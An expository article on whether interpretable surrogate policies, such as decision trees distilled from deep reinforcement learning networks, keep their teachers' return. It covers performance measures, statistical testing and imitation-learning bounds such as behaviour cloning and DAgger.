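# Whether interpretable surrogate policies keep the performance of off-policy and on-policy deep reinforcement learning

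## Deep reinforcement learning policies and the simple policies that copy them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect more reward. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network. Such networks play video games and steer simulated robots well, but their decisions depend on thousands or millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from the weights what the network will do next. One response is to fit a much simpler policy, such as a small decision tree, to the network's behaviour and use it in place of the network. This is worth doing only if the simple policy collects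 about as much reward as the network did, which may depend on how the network learned, on the task, or on how simple the copy has to be.

### States, actions and returns

CartPole is a standard practice task in which a cart slides along a track with a pole hinged on top, and the agent has to keep the pole from falling. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page, the official description of the task, defines the state as four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent has two actions, pushing the cart left or right, and earns a reward of 1 at every step. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The return, or total reward of an episode, is therefore at most 500, and the page lists 475 as the threshold for a good policy.

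A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability. CartPole starts each episode from a slightly different random state, so the same policy can earn different returns. Researchers therefore compare policies by their expected return, J(π), which they estimate by averaging returns over episodes.

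The state value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows its policy. The action value, or Q-value, Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy after that. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage of the action. In CartPole, the two possible pushes have similar Q-values while the pole stands upright, because the next push can undo a wrong one. The Q-values differ much more when the pole is near 12 degrees, because a wrong push then ends the episode.

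During training, most algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.99, a state from which the pole never falls is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which sums to 100. The 500-step limit need not lower that value. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the software library that contains CartPole, distinguishes termination, such as a fall, after which no reward can follow, from truncation, where time runs out on an episode that could have continued. At a truncation, the learning algorithm uses its estimate of the last state's value in place of the rewards that would have followed. Reported scores are usually undiscounted sums, so they are on a different scale from the network's value estimates.

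### How the networks learn

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN. The network takes a state as input and outputs an estimated Q-value for each action. During training, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability it acts at random to learn about other actions. It stores each step (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay memory. For every update, the algorithm draws a random batch of stored steps and moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Many of the stored steps come from older versions of the network, but DQN can still learn from them because the update uses the best next action rather than the one the agent took, which makes DQN an off-policy algorithm.

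A2C and PPO learn from fresh data. A2C is a variant of the A3C algorithm of Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and it has two parts: an actor, which gives each action a probability, and a critic, which estimates V(s). The agent plays a few steps with its current policy. For each action taken, the algorithm adds up the rewards that followed and the critic's value for the state reached at the end, and subtracts the critic's value for the starting state. The result estimates the advantage. If it is positive, the algorithm raises the probability of that action; if negative, it lowers it. Then the agent plays again with the changed policy. PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, makes several passes over each batch before collecting a new one. To keep those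 passes from changing the policy too much, it looks at the ratio between an action's new and old probability and removes any gain from pushing that ratio outside a narrow band, for example 0.8 to 1.2. (Schulman and colleagues call the function that PPO maximises a "surrogate" objective. It has nothing to do with surrogate policies.)

SAC and TD3 reuse data from the replay memory because new data are hard to collect. Both deal with continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint, so they can't pick the action with the highest Q-value from a short list. Instead, they train a critic, which estimates the Q-value Q(s, a) of an action in a given state, and an actor, which learns to produce actions with high Q-values. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes SAC's actor as outputting the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution,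 from which it draws an action. SAC maximises reward plus, at each step, α times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random the policy is, so that the agent succeeds at the task while acting as randomly as it can. The actor in TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) gives a single action for each state. "Twin" refers to the two critics, and TD3 uses the lower of their two estimates. "Delayed" refers to the actor, which TD3 updates less often than the critics.

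| Algorithm | Data for training | What it learns | What is left after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | off-policy | values only | a Q-value for each action on a finite list |
| A2C, PPO | on-policy | actor and critic | action probabilities and a state value V(s) |
| SAC, TD3 | off-policy | actor and critic | an actor with continuous actions and a critic Q(s, a) |

For one state of CartPole, a trained DQN might estimate a return of 96 for pushing left and 98 for pushing right. For the same state, a trained PPO network might give probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and a state value of 98. Both would usually push right, but only the DQN output includes an estimate of how much lower the return would be after pushing left. PPO also handles continuous actions, for which its actor outputs a Gaussian distribution, as SAC's does.

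The table classifies algorithms by where their training data come from (off-policy or on-policy) and by what they learn (value-based or actor-critic). These distinctions are easy to confuse because the best-known algorithms, DQN and PPO, differ in both. DQN is off-policy and value-based, while PPO is an on-policy actor-critic. However, SAC and TD3 are off-policy actor-critics, and the older Sarsa algorithm, which learns Q-values from the actions its current policy takes, is on-policy and value-based. So if copies of DQN policies keep a larger or smaller share of the original return than copies of PPO policies do, this alone doesn't show that the source of the training data caused the difference.

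### The simple policies

The networks are large even for small tasks. In their robot experiments Schulman and colleagues used a policy network with two layers of 64 units, and a network of that shape for CartPole would have 4,610 weights. A surrogate replaces it with something that fits on a few lines. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 34 works that fit surrogates to trained policies, and half of them use decision trees. A hand-made tree for CartPole could look like this:

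```
if pole angle > 0.05:                 push right
else if pole angular velocity > 0.2:  push right
else:                                 push left
```

Each test in this tree uses one feature of the state. On a plot of angle against angular velocity, the borders between "left" and "right" would all run parallel to one of the axes, hence the name axis-parallel tree. A linear rule weighs all the features at once. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, derived this one from a PPO policy for CartPole:

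```
f = -0.193*position - 0.523*velocity - angle - angular_velocity + 0.0014
if f > 0:  push left
else:      push right
```

A reader can see some of the rule's behaviour in its five numbers. All four weights are negative, so when the pole is upright and at rest but the cart is well to the right of the centre, the rule pushes the cart further right. This helps because the push tips the pole to the left, and the cart can then follow the pole back towards the middle.

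With more than two actions, a linear surrogate computes a score for each action and takes the highest. Researchers often fit the scores by logistic regression, which also converts them into probabilities. An oblique tree combines the two forms above by testing a weighted sum of features at each split. It can represent a slanted boundary with one test, where an axis-parallel tree needs many to approximate it in steps, but each test is harder to understand. An additive model fits a separate curve to each feature and adds the results, so the effect of the pole's angle can be plotted separately from that of the cart's speed. Short programs are the most general family and may contain conditions, arithmetic and sometimes loops.

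A policy from one of these families can still be hard to read. A tree with thousands of leaves is at least as hard to follow as a small network. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) tried to measure readability without human judges. They wrote each surrogate out as plain Python, one operation after another, and recorded the program's size in bytes and the time it took to compute an action. Trees scored as more interpretable than small neural networks on computing time, because a tree follows only one branch for each decision, but small networks could score better on program size. These measures are crude stand-ins for human understanding, but they show that the ranking of policies by interpretability depends on the measure used, and that a surrogate's size matters as much as its type.

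### Copying a network or starting from nothing

A simple policy can be distilled from a trained network or learned directly from the reward. Distillation records which actions the trained network, called the teacher, chooses in many states, then fits the surrogate to those records as one would fit any classifier. In the simplest version, the records cover only states that the teacher visits; the DAgger family of methods adds states that the surrogate visits. Direct learning uses the reward to search for a good tree, formula or program without a teacher. Saulières lists 54 works that do this, including some on trees whose thresholds can be tuned by the same gradient methods as a network's weights, and some on formulas evolved by genetic programming.

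Li and colleagues argue that direct search usually needs expert knowledge to get started and is often limited to small problems, whereas distillation can use whatever algorithm trains networks best. However, distillation adds a second source of error. A distilled tree may score badly because no tree of that size can do the task, or because distillation failed to find one that can. Directly trained policies have no teacher, so they cannot show how much of a teacher's return is retained, but they help to distinguish these two cases. If a directly trained tree of the same size does well where the distilled one fails, the size of the tree did not cause the failure.

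### Why the copy should run

A surrogate can explain a network that still chooses the actions, or it can replace the network. One advantage of replacing it is that users can inspect the policy directly. Li and colleagues point out that explanations of single decisions, such as scores for how much each feature contributed, do not let a user reproduce or predict what the agent will do in general. When a short rule chooses the actions, a user can work out what the agent will do by reading the rule.

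Formal verification gives a stronger reason to replace the network with the tree. Kohler and colleagues give the example of LunarLander, a task in which the agent lands a small spacecraft. A solver can check whether the policy would ever push the craft downwards when close to the ground, and it either finds such a state or proves that none exists. For neural networks, the time such proofs take can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, according to earlier work by Barceló and colleagues that Kohler and colleagues cite. Kohler and colleagues' own timings on small networks fitted that pattern. A proof about a tree applies only to the tree, so if the network still flies the craft, it may do what the tree was proven never to do.

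An engineer who objects to one branch of a decision tree can change its threshold and know exactly which states the change affects. Retraining a network to remove one behaviour may also change how it acts in other states.

### The tasks

Most experiments on surrogates use tasks from five groups, which differ greatly in how much a policy has to take in.

- Classic control covers simple physics problems such as CartPole and MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, with states of two to six numbers.
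- LunarLander has a state of eight numbers and four actions (three engines to fire, or none), and the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* page counts an episode as solved at 200 points; there is also a version with continuous throttles.
- The MuJoCo robots are simulated bodies that have to swim, hop, walk or run, and in the four that Kohler and colleagues used, the policy reads 8 to 17 numbers and sets two to six continuous motor commands at every step.
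- Atari from pixels gives the policy the screen of an old video game, which the 2013 DQN shrank to four successive greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers.
- Atari from object positions replaces the screen with a list of where things are, which takes 20 numbers for Pong and 180 for Seaquest in the version that Kohler and colleagues used.

The boundaries between these groups vary from paper to paper. Kohler and colleagues, for instance, count LunarLander among their classic tasks, so their "classic control" averages include problems harder than CartPole. The two forms of Atari also put very different demands on a surrogate. A person would learn little from a tree that tests the brightness of single pixels, so several of the tree-fitting methods in Saulières's survey turn the image into objects or sprites with coordinates before fitting the tree.

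## What counts as preserving performance

Researchers use several measures of whether a surrogate collects about as much return as its teacher, and a surrogate can pass on one measure and fail on another. Many of the numbers below come from *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), in which Ringer and Tokic converted ten trained networks into decision trees with at most 1,024 leaves.

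### Return ratios and normalised scores

The simplest measure divides one expected return by the other:

```
return ratio = J_surrogate / J_teacher
```

Dividing the surrogate's return by the teacher's works if returns are positive and a return of zero means that the policy achieved nothing. In HalfCheetah, a MuJoCo running task, Ringer and Tokic's SAC teacher had a return of 8,898 and its tree had a return of 5,023, which is 56% of the teacher's.

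In MountainCar the agent loses a point at every step until the car leaves the valley, so every return is negative. A DQN teacher scored −101 and its tree −102. The tree took one more step on average, but dividing its score by the teacher's gives 101%, as if it had done better. This ratio rises as the tree gets worse. On Pendulum, where returns are also negative, the teacher scored −174 and the tree −207, for a ratio of 119%.

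Ratios also become unstable when the teacher's return is near zero, which can happen in LunarLander because a policy can gain or lose points. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) reports ratios between −1,471% and 198% for three surrogates of one DQN teacher on that task. These percentages are hard to interpret without the teacher's own return. A ratio of −1,471% is a return of −294 if the teacher earned 20 points, and −2,942 if it earned 200.

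Both problems arise because the ratio depends on where the task's designer put the zero of the reward scale. The normalised score uses the return of a random policy as its zero instead:

```
normalised score = (J_surrogate − J_random) / (J_teacher − J_random)
```

A random policy in MountainCar practically never leaves the valley within the 200 steps allowed, so it scores −200. The tree's normalised score is then (−102 + 200)/(−101 + 200) = 98/99, or 99%, which correctly puts it just below the teacher. Adding the same constant to all three returns, or multiplying them all by the same positive constant, leaves the score unchanged. The score can therefore be used to compare tasks whose returns differ in scale and sign, which is the reason *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for using it.

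| Case | Teacher | Surrogate | Random | Return ratio | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, DQN teacher | −101 | −102 | −200 | 101% | 99% |
| HalfCheetah, SAC teacher | 8,898 | 5,023 | −280 | 56% | 58% |
| Invented: teacher near zero | 5 | −20 | −200 | −400% | 88% |
| Invented: teacher near random | −190 | −180 | −200 | 95% | 200% |

The normalised score fails in the last row, where the teacher barely beats a random policy. The denominator is small, so the score becomes as unstable as the ratio does near zero. Retention is not worth reporting for such a teacher, because it has learned almost nothing that a surrogate could retain.

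The random policy's return can also depend on arbitrary choices. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that MountainCar originally had no early time limit, and that the 200-step limit, added later, hides how badly some policies do. With a limit of 1,000 steps, a random policy that stayed stuck would score −1,000, and the same tree would have a normalised score of 99.9%.

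Papers also differ in which return they use as the top of the scale. D4RL, a benchmark for learning from stored data, uses the return of a fixed expert for each task. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists HalfCheetah reference returns of −280 for random play and 12,135 for the expert. On that scale, Ringer and Tokic's tree would score 43 out of 100 and its teacher 74. Only the tree's share of its teacher's gain over random play, 58%, measures retention.

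Some authors clip the score to the range from random to expert performance, as *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation* does. Clipping gives a lander that crashes at once the same score as one that fires its engines at random, and it hides any improvement of a surrogate over its teacher.

### Solved thresholds and maximum scores

Many tasks count as solved at a set return, such as 475 for CartPole and 200 for LunarLander. A surrogate that reaches this threshold is good enough for the task by that standard, which is often what a user needs to know, but it may still earn a lower return than its teacher.

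Where the Gymnasium library gives no threshold, Ringer and Tokic chose their own, such as 1,500 for Walker2d, a simulated walking robot. The robot earns one point per step for staying upright, so it would collect about 1,000 points by standing still for 1,000 steps. Reaching 1,500 requires about half a point more per step for moving forwards. Their SAC teacher earned 3,917 and the tree 1,815, so the tree passes with 46% of the teacher's return.

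The opposite happened on Pendulum, where the threshold is −200. The teacher passes at −174 and the tree fails at −207. However, the 33-point gap between them is small compared with the standard deviations of their returns, which were 107 for the teacher and 212 for the tree. The tree could easily pass on a new set of episodes.

Comparing returns is also less informative when both policies reach the highest possible score. Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, copied a DQN policy for an older version of CartPole, which ends after 200 steps. The network had 38,531 parameters and scored 200 in every test episode. A tree with three tests also averaged 200. Every measure based on return gives this tree 100%, but balancing for 200 steps from a nearly upright start is too easy a task to distinguish the two policies.

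Policies with the same maximum score can behave quite differently. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a TD3 teacher scored the maximum of 1,000 in every episode, and the tree distilled from it lasted the full 1,000 steps in all 50 episodes. The teacher applied smooth, damped forces, while the tree switched rapidly between directions, which could wear out a real motor. The reward did not reflect this difference. Longer episodes, harder starting states or a penalty for abrupt actions can distinguish policies that tie at the maximum.

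A surrogate can also match its teacher because the teacher is trivial. Qian and colleagues' A2C teachers for the Atari games MsPacman and RoadRunner pressed the same button at every step. A tree with a single leaf copies such a teacher perfectly, so Qian and colleagues were right to draw no conclusion from these cases. Any report of retained performance should therefore include the teacher's return.

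### Fidelity

Fidelity compares actions instead of returns. For a set of test states S, it is

```
fidelity = (number of states in S where surrogate and teacher choose the same action)
           / (number of states in S)
```

The result depends on which states are in S. They can come from the teacher's episodes, from the surrogate's episodes or from a regular grid over all possible states. Dahlin and colleagues used a grid for CartPole and noted that it probably included many states that a good policy rarely visits. If S comes from the teacher's episodes, it leaves out the unfamiliar states that the surrogate reaches after its own mistakes.

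High fidelity may also be easy to reach. If a teacher fires the main engine in 70% of states, a policy that always fires it has a fidelity of 70%. Continuous actions almost never match exactly, so researchers have to measure how far the surrogate's action is from the teacher's.

Even a well-measured fidelity does not determine the return, because it counts all disagreements equally, although some reduce the return more than others. Suppose that one CartPole surrogate disagrees with its teacher in 20% of states, but only while the pole is upright and a wrong push is easy to correct. It may still score 500. Another surrogate disagrees in only 1% of states, all of them with the pole close to 12 degrees. Its fidelity is 99%, but its episodes end the first time the pole tilts that far. Fidelity can also understate how well a surrogate performs. If two buttons have the same effect, pressing a different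 one from the teacher counts as an error but does not change the return.

Published results fit this account. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2025) found that one surrogate of a PPO policy for MsPacman had a fidelity of 82.9% but a poor return, while a tree copied from a DQN policy for RoadRunner had a fidelity of 54.7% but slightly outscored its teacher. These surrogates played different games, so the comparison is loose. Qian and colleagues later compared two surrogates of a single LunarLander teacher and again found that the one with higher fidelity performed worse. In a car-racing task, Dahlin and colleagues found that surrogates could hardly drive even when their fidelity reached about 60%, which is higher than that of the RoadRunner tree.

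Fidelity is only indirect evidence that a surrogate retains its teacher network's performance. It is still useful for finding where the surrogate departs from the teacher, and it matters in its own right if people will use the surrogate to explain the teacher.

### A distance between value functions

Dahlin and colleagues also proposed a measure that looks at returns from many starting points. They place the teacher in a chosen state s, let it play to the end of the episode and record the return, V_teacher(s). They do the same with the surrogate and repeat this for m starting states. The distance is the root-mean-square difference, divided by the largest absolute return of the surrogate:

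```
            sqrt( (1/m) · Σ (V_teacher(s) − V_surrogate(s))² )
distance =  --------------------------------------------------
                        max |V_surrogate(s)|
```

A distance of zero means that the two policies get the same return from every tested state, even if they choose different actions. Unlike fidelity, the distance therefore ignores disagreements that don't affect the return. It can also distinguish policies that both reach the maximum return in ordinary episodes, because it includes starting states from which recovery is hard.

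However, squaring removes the sign of the difference, so this distance does not measure retention. Suppose a teacher earns −100 and −150 from two starting states. A surrogate that earns −90 and −140 is better from both and has a distance of 10/140, or 7.1%. One that earns −110 and −160 is worse from both and has a distance of 10/160, or 6.3%. The worse surrogate has the smaller distance because its larger losses increase the denominator.

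The measure also did badly in its first test. Dahlin and colleagues fitted trees of depth 2 to 9 to a DQN policy for MountainCar and computed the distance from a grid of 400 starting states. For ordinary trees, the distance rose slightly with depth, even though fidelity also rose and the trees of depth 7 or more matched or slightly exceeded the teacher's return. The authors concluded that fidelity predicted performance better than their distance did. One likely reason is that real episodes always start with the car at rest near the bottom of the valley, whereas the grid gives equal weight to fast-moving cars high on the slopes.

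The normalised score is therefore the best main measure of how much performance the surrogate keeps, provided that the teacher clearly outperforms a random policy and neither the teacher nor the surrogate scores near the task's minimum or maximum.

### Spread over episodes and over training runs

We estimate J(π) by averaging the returns of n episodes. If the returns of single episodes have standard deviation s, this average has a standard error of s/√n. Ringer and Tokic's tree for the continuous version of LunarLander averaged 236 with a standard deviation of 96. Over 100 episodes, the standard error would be 9.6, and a 95% confidence interval would extend about 19 points to either side of the average. Patterson and colleagues stress that the standard deviation and the confidence interval measure different things. The standard deviation measures how much the policy's returns vary and stays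 at about 96 however many episodes one runs, while the confidence interval measures how precisely one knows the average and narrows with more episodes.

More episodes reduce the uncertainty about how well one trained policy performs, but not the variation between training runs. Training the same algorithm with a different random seed produces a different network, because the initial weights, the exploration and the order of the stored data all change. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". Distillation adds another source of variation, because a new sample of states can produce a different surrogate tree.

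Patterson and colleagues trained DQN many times on a small navigation task and found that about 5% of the runs ended in very poor policies. A sample of ten runs would miss these failures about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), making the average look higher and more certain than it is. Patterson and colleagues consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and even 30 can be too few when the results are very skewed.

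In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues present tools for experiments with few runs, which they also released as a software library, rliable. They recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of the normalised scores and averages the rest. They estimate its uncertainty with a stratified bootstrap, which randomly draws the same number of runs from each task's existing runs, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the interquartile mean. This is repeated thousands of times, and the range that holds the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. In their tests on 26 Atari games, the intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

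Kohler and colleagues used this library to compare ways of fitting surrogates, with normalised scores averaged over 100 episodes. The interquartile mean suits comparisons across many tasks because a few extreme games can dominate an ordinary average. It is less suited to judging retention because it can exclude rare failures, which are often what a user most needs to know about. If 16 of 20 surrogates match their teachers and the other four score 0, the ordinary mean is 0.8 but the interquartile mean is 1. Patterson and colleagues raise the same objection about DQN agents that fly off the screen in LunarLander.

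The optimality gap, another measure in rliable, measures retention better. It is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, with scores above the target counted as equal to it. If the target is the teacher's score of 1, surrogates that beat their teachers cannot offset the low scores of those that fall short, and the gap in this example is 0.2.

### Choosing the best of many surrogates

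Fitting a tree takes little time, so researchers often fit many and report the best. Kohler and colleagues fitted about 40,000 surrogates in all. Picking the surrogate with the highest measured return from a large pool favours those that scored well by chance in their test episodes.

Suppose 100 trees for LunarLander all have a true expected return of 236, with a standard deviation of 96 across episodes, and each is tested on 100 episodes. Their measured averages will scatter around 236 with a standard error of 9.6. The highest will be, on average, about 2.5 standard errors above the true value, at 260. Ringer and Tokic's teacher for this task averaged 262, so a researcher who reported the best tree would find a loss of about 2 points when the true loss is 26.

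The remedy for selection bias is to choose the surrogate on one set of episodes and measure it again on fresh ones. Patterson and colleagues describe this two-stage procedure for choosing a training algorithm's settings. The second measurement is unbiased for the chosen candidate, even if that candidate is not the best in the pool. That possibility hardly matters for a surrogate, since the user will run the one that was chosen. Agarwal and colleagues show that the bias is large enough to mislead in practice, because reporting maximum scores instead of final ones on the Atari games changed the results by more than the actual differences between algorithms.

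### Showing that nothing was lost

Papers sometimes say that a surrogate matches its teacher because a statistical test found no significant difference between their returns. Such a test measures the evidence against the assumption that the returns are equal. A non-significant result may only mean that there was little evidence of any kind, and Agarwal and colleagues list treating it as evidence of equality among the common misreadings of significance tests.

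If "no significant difference" counts as preserving performance, researchers can meet that standard by running fewer test episodes. In continuous LunarLander, the teacher averaged 262 with a standard deviation of 64, and the tree averaged 236 with a standard deviation of 96. If each average came from only ten episodes, the standard error of the difference would be √(64²/10 + 96²/10), or about 36, and the 26-point loss would be far from significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the loss would run from about −46 to 98 points, so the tree might have lost more than a third of the teacher's return. With 100 episodes each, the same 26-point loss would be significant.

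A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher fixes in advance a margin Δ, the largest loss that would still count as preservation. The test assumes that the surrogate loses at least Δ and asks whether the data rule this out:

```
preserved if  (mean_teacher − mean_surrogate) + 1.645 · standard error < Δ
```

The factor 1.645 limits the risk of a false pass to 5%. With too few episodes, the standard error is large and the surrogate fails, so a lack of data no longer helps it pass. Patterson and colleagues prefer confidence intervals to significance tests because intervals also show how large a difference might be. The inequality provides both, since its left-hand side is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the loss.

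The MountainCar tree would pass if each average came from 100 episodes. The teacher leads a random policy by 99 points, so a margin of 5% of that lead is about 5 points. The standard deviations were 10 for the teacher and 11 for the tree, so the upper limit for the loss would be 1 + 1.645 × 1.5, or about 3.4 points. For the continuous LunarLander tree, 100 episodes would give an upper limit of about 45 points, which is 17% of the teacher's return.

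Ringer and Tokic decide whether to keep a simplified tree using what they call a "non-inferiority test". The test compares the new tree's average return with a cut-off, set as a percentage of the absolute value of the original return. Using the absolute value makes the test work for negative returns, but the test doesn't include the standard error, so a tree can pass by luck.

The number of episodes needed follows from the margin, the spread and the risks one accepts. If the two policies are in truth equally good, the number for each policy is

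```
n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · (s_teacher² + s_surrogate²) / Δ²
```

where 0.842 corresponds to a power of 80%, meaning that an equally good surrogate passes four times out of five. For continuous LunarLander, a margin of 5% of 262 is 13.1 points, and n = 6.18 × (64² + 96²) / 13.1², or about 480 episodes per policy. A margin of 10% would need only 120. If the surrogate is really 5 points worse, which is still within the 5% margin, the number rises to about 1,250. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, give similar guidance for ordinary tests of whether two training algorithms differ, and warn that the error rates can be wrong when returns do not follow the distribution that a test assumes.

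Running both policies from the same starting states can reduce the number of episodes needed. Patterson and colleagues recommend this pairing because a difficult start then affects both returns and partly cancels out in the difference. If the paired returns had a correlation of 0.5, about 260 pairs of episodes would be enough instead of 480.

All these numbers apply to one teacher and one surrogate. A claim about SAC policies in general has to cover other networks that SAC might have produced, so the sample size is the number of trained teachers, each paired with its surrogate. If the standard deviation of the loss across teachers were 20 points, a study would need about 15 separately trained teachers to show, with the same margin and risks, that the average loss is below 13.1 points, even with unlimited episodes for each pair.

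## How copying errors turn into lost return

High fidelity does not guarantee a high return, partly because a surrogate's actions determine which states it meets next. Mislabeling one photograph does not make an image classifier's next photograph harder, but pushing the cart the wrong way tilts the pole further, which may put the surrogate in a state missing from its training data. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, observed this problem in the video game Super Mario Bros. Their teacher, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recorded games did not show how to escape one at close range. The copy often got stuck against obstacles, and more recordings of the teacher did not help.

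### The performance-difference lemma

An exact formula, the performance-difference lemma, links single errors to the lost return. Take episodes of T steps, and let V_t(s) and Q_t(s, a) be the teacher's state value and Q-value at step t, without discounting. The gap V_t(s) − Q_t(s, a) is the price of taking action a once, which is the teacher's advantage with the sign reversed. Then

```
J_teacher − J_surrogate = Σ (t = 1 to T)  E[ V_t(s_t) − Q_t(s_t, a_t) ]
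```

where s_t is the state that the surrogate reaches at step t, a_t is the action it takes there, and E is the average over the surrogate's episodes. In words, the loss in return is the sum of the teacher's advantage gaps over the states that the surrogate itself visits.

The proof has the surrogate act for the first k steps of an episode and the teacher for the rest. The return is the teacher's when k = 0 and the surrogate's when k = T. Raising k by one changes who acts at a single step. In both cases the surrogate acts before that step and the teacher acts after it, so the return changes by exactly one gap. Adding up the T changes gives the formula.

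Suppose a robot earns one point for each step it stays on its feet, for up to 100 steps, and the teacher never falls. The surrogate copies the teacher for 40 steps and then takes an action that makes the robot fall. From step 41 the teacher would have earned another 60 points, but after the wrong action even the teacher could earn none, so the gap at that step is 60. All the other gaps are zero, so the gaps add up to the 60 points that the surrogate loses.

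Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use the lemma to show that a surrogate that almost always agrees with its teacher can earn far less than one that rarely does. In their example, a corridor has an exit near its left end that is worth T points and a prize at its right end that is worth slightly less. The teacher walks left and takes the exit. A surrogate that always walks left differs from the teacher only at the exit but earns nothing, while one that always walks right differs at almost every step and earns nearly T points. Its steps to the right lose no return as long as the teacher could still turn back and reach the exit in time.

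### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of distillation, runs the teacher for some episodes, records each state with the action the teacher took, and fits the surrogate to these pairs.

Ross and colleagues give a bound for the result, which they state in costs and which in terms of return is

```
J_teacher − J_surrogate ≤ T² · ε
```

Here ε is the probability that the surrogate and the teacher choose different actions in a state drawn at random from the teacher's episodes. The bound assumes that the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1 and that ε is the true error rate, not just the rate on the recorded states. It makes no other assumption about the task. The bound multiplies the chance that the surrogate ever leaves the teacher's path, which is at most Tε over T steps, by the most return it could then lose, which is T.

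Some tasks come close to this worst case. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. If the program has an error rate of 1% when given the correct previous item, the formula for this example gives about 225 errors in a sequence of 500 when it uses its own predictions instead. The error rate rises from 1% to 45% because each mistake also makes the following predictions wrong, until another mistake cancels it.

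Continuous actions almost never match exactly, so ε is close to 1 and the bound is not very informative. Other error measures do not guarantee anything better. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a copy can satisfy a standard bound on its error in the teacher's episodes and still have that error grow as 2^T.

Two policy distillation methods try to correct for the wrong states without collecting new ones. In *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) start from the lemma and note that one could weight each recorded state by how much more often the tree visits it than the teacher does. They leave out the weights because the weights can't be known before the tree exists. This is reasonable for a large tree that stays close to the teacher, but for small trees they had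 to add a penalty for every disagreement with the teacher.

*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) also sums the advantages over the teacher's states, then subtracts a penalty for the distance between the two policies. The penalty is the squared distance times γ/(2(1 − γ)³), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 that multiplier is 495,000, while the discounted return cannot exceed 100 if rewards are at most 1. The formula is useful as a training objective, but it gives no meaningful guarantee unless the two policies are almost identical.

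### DAgger

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects the missing states by letting the surrogate play:

1. Fit a first surrogate by behaviour cloning.
2. Run the current surrogate for some episodes and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the teacher which action it would take in each of these states, and add the answers to the data.
4. Fit a new surrogate to all the data collected so far, and return to step 2.
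5. After N rounds, keep the surrogate that does best in a validation test.

In DAgger's early rounds, the teacher can choose some of the actions so that a weak surrogate doesn't fill the data with states a better one would never reach. DAgger needs a teacher that can label any state with the action it would take there. This is slow for a human driver, but a trained network can label thousands of states in seconds.

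The corresponding bound is

```
J_teacher − J_surrogate ≤ u · T · ε
```

Now ε is the error rate in the states that the surrogate visits, and u is the largest gap in the lemma, meaning the most return that a single wrong action can lose if the teacher chooses every later action. The bound follows from the lemma because the surrogate's action differs from the teacher's in a share ε of the T steps, and each of these errors reduces the return by at most u.

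If the teacher can return to its usual states within a few steps of any mistake, u is small and does not grow with T, but if one mistake can lose the reward for the rest of the episode, u is as large as T. The bound is then no better than the one for behaviour cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) calls u the recoverability parameter.

The inequality holds for any surrogate, however it was obtained. DAgger guarantees that one of its surrogates will have an error rate close to the lowest that any single surrogate of the chosen type could achieve on the states from all rounds. This guarantee requires a suitable fitting method and a number of rounds proportional to uT, up to logarithmic factors. It also adds a term to the bound that doesn't grow with T.

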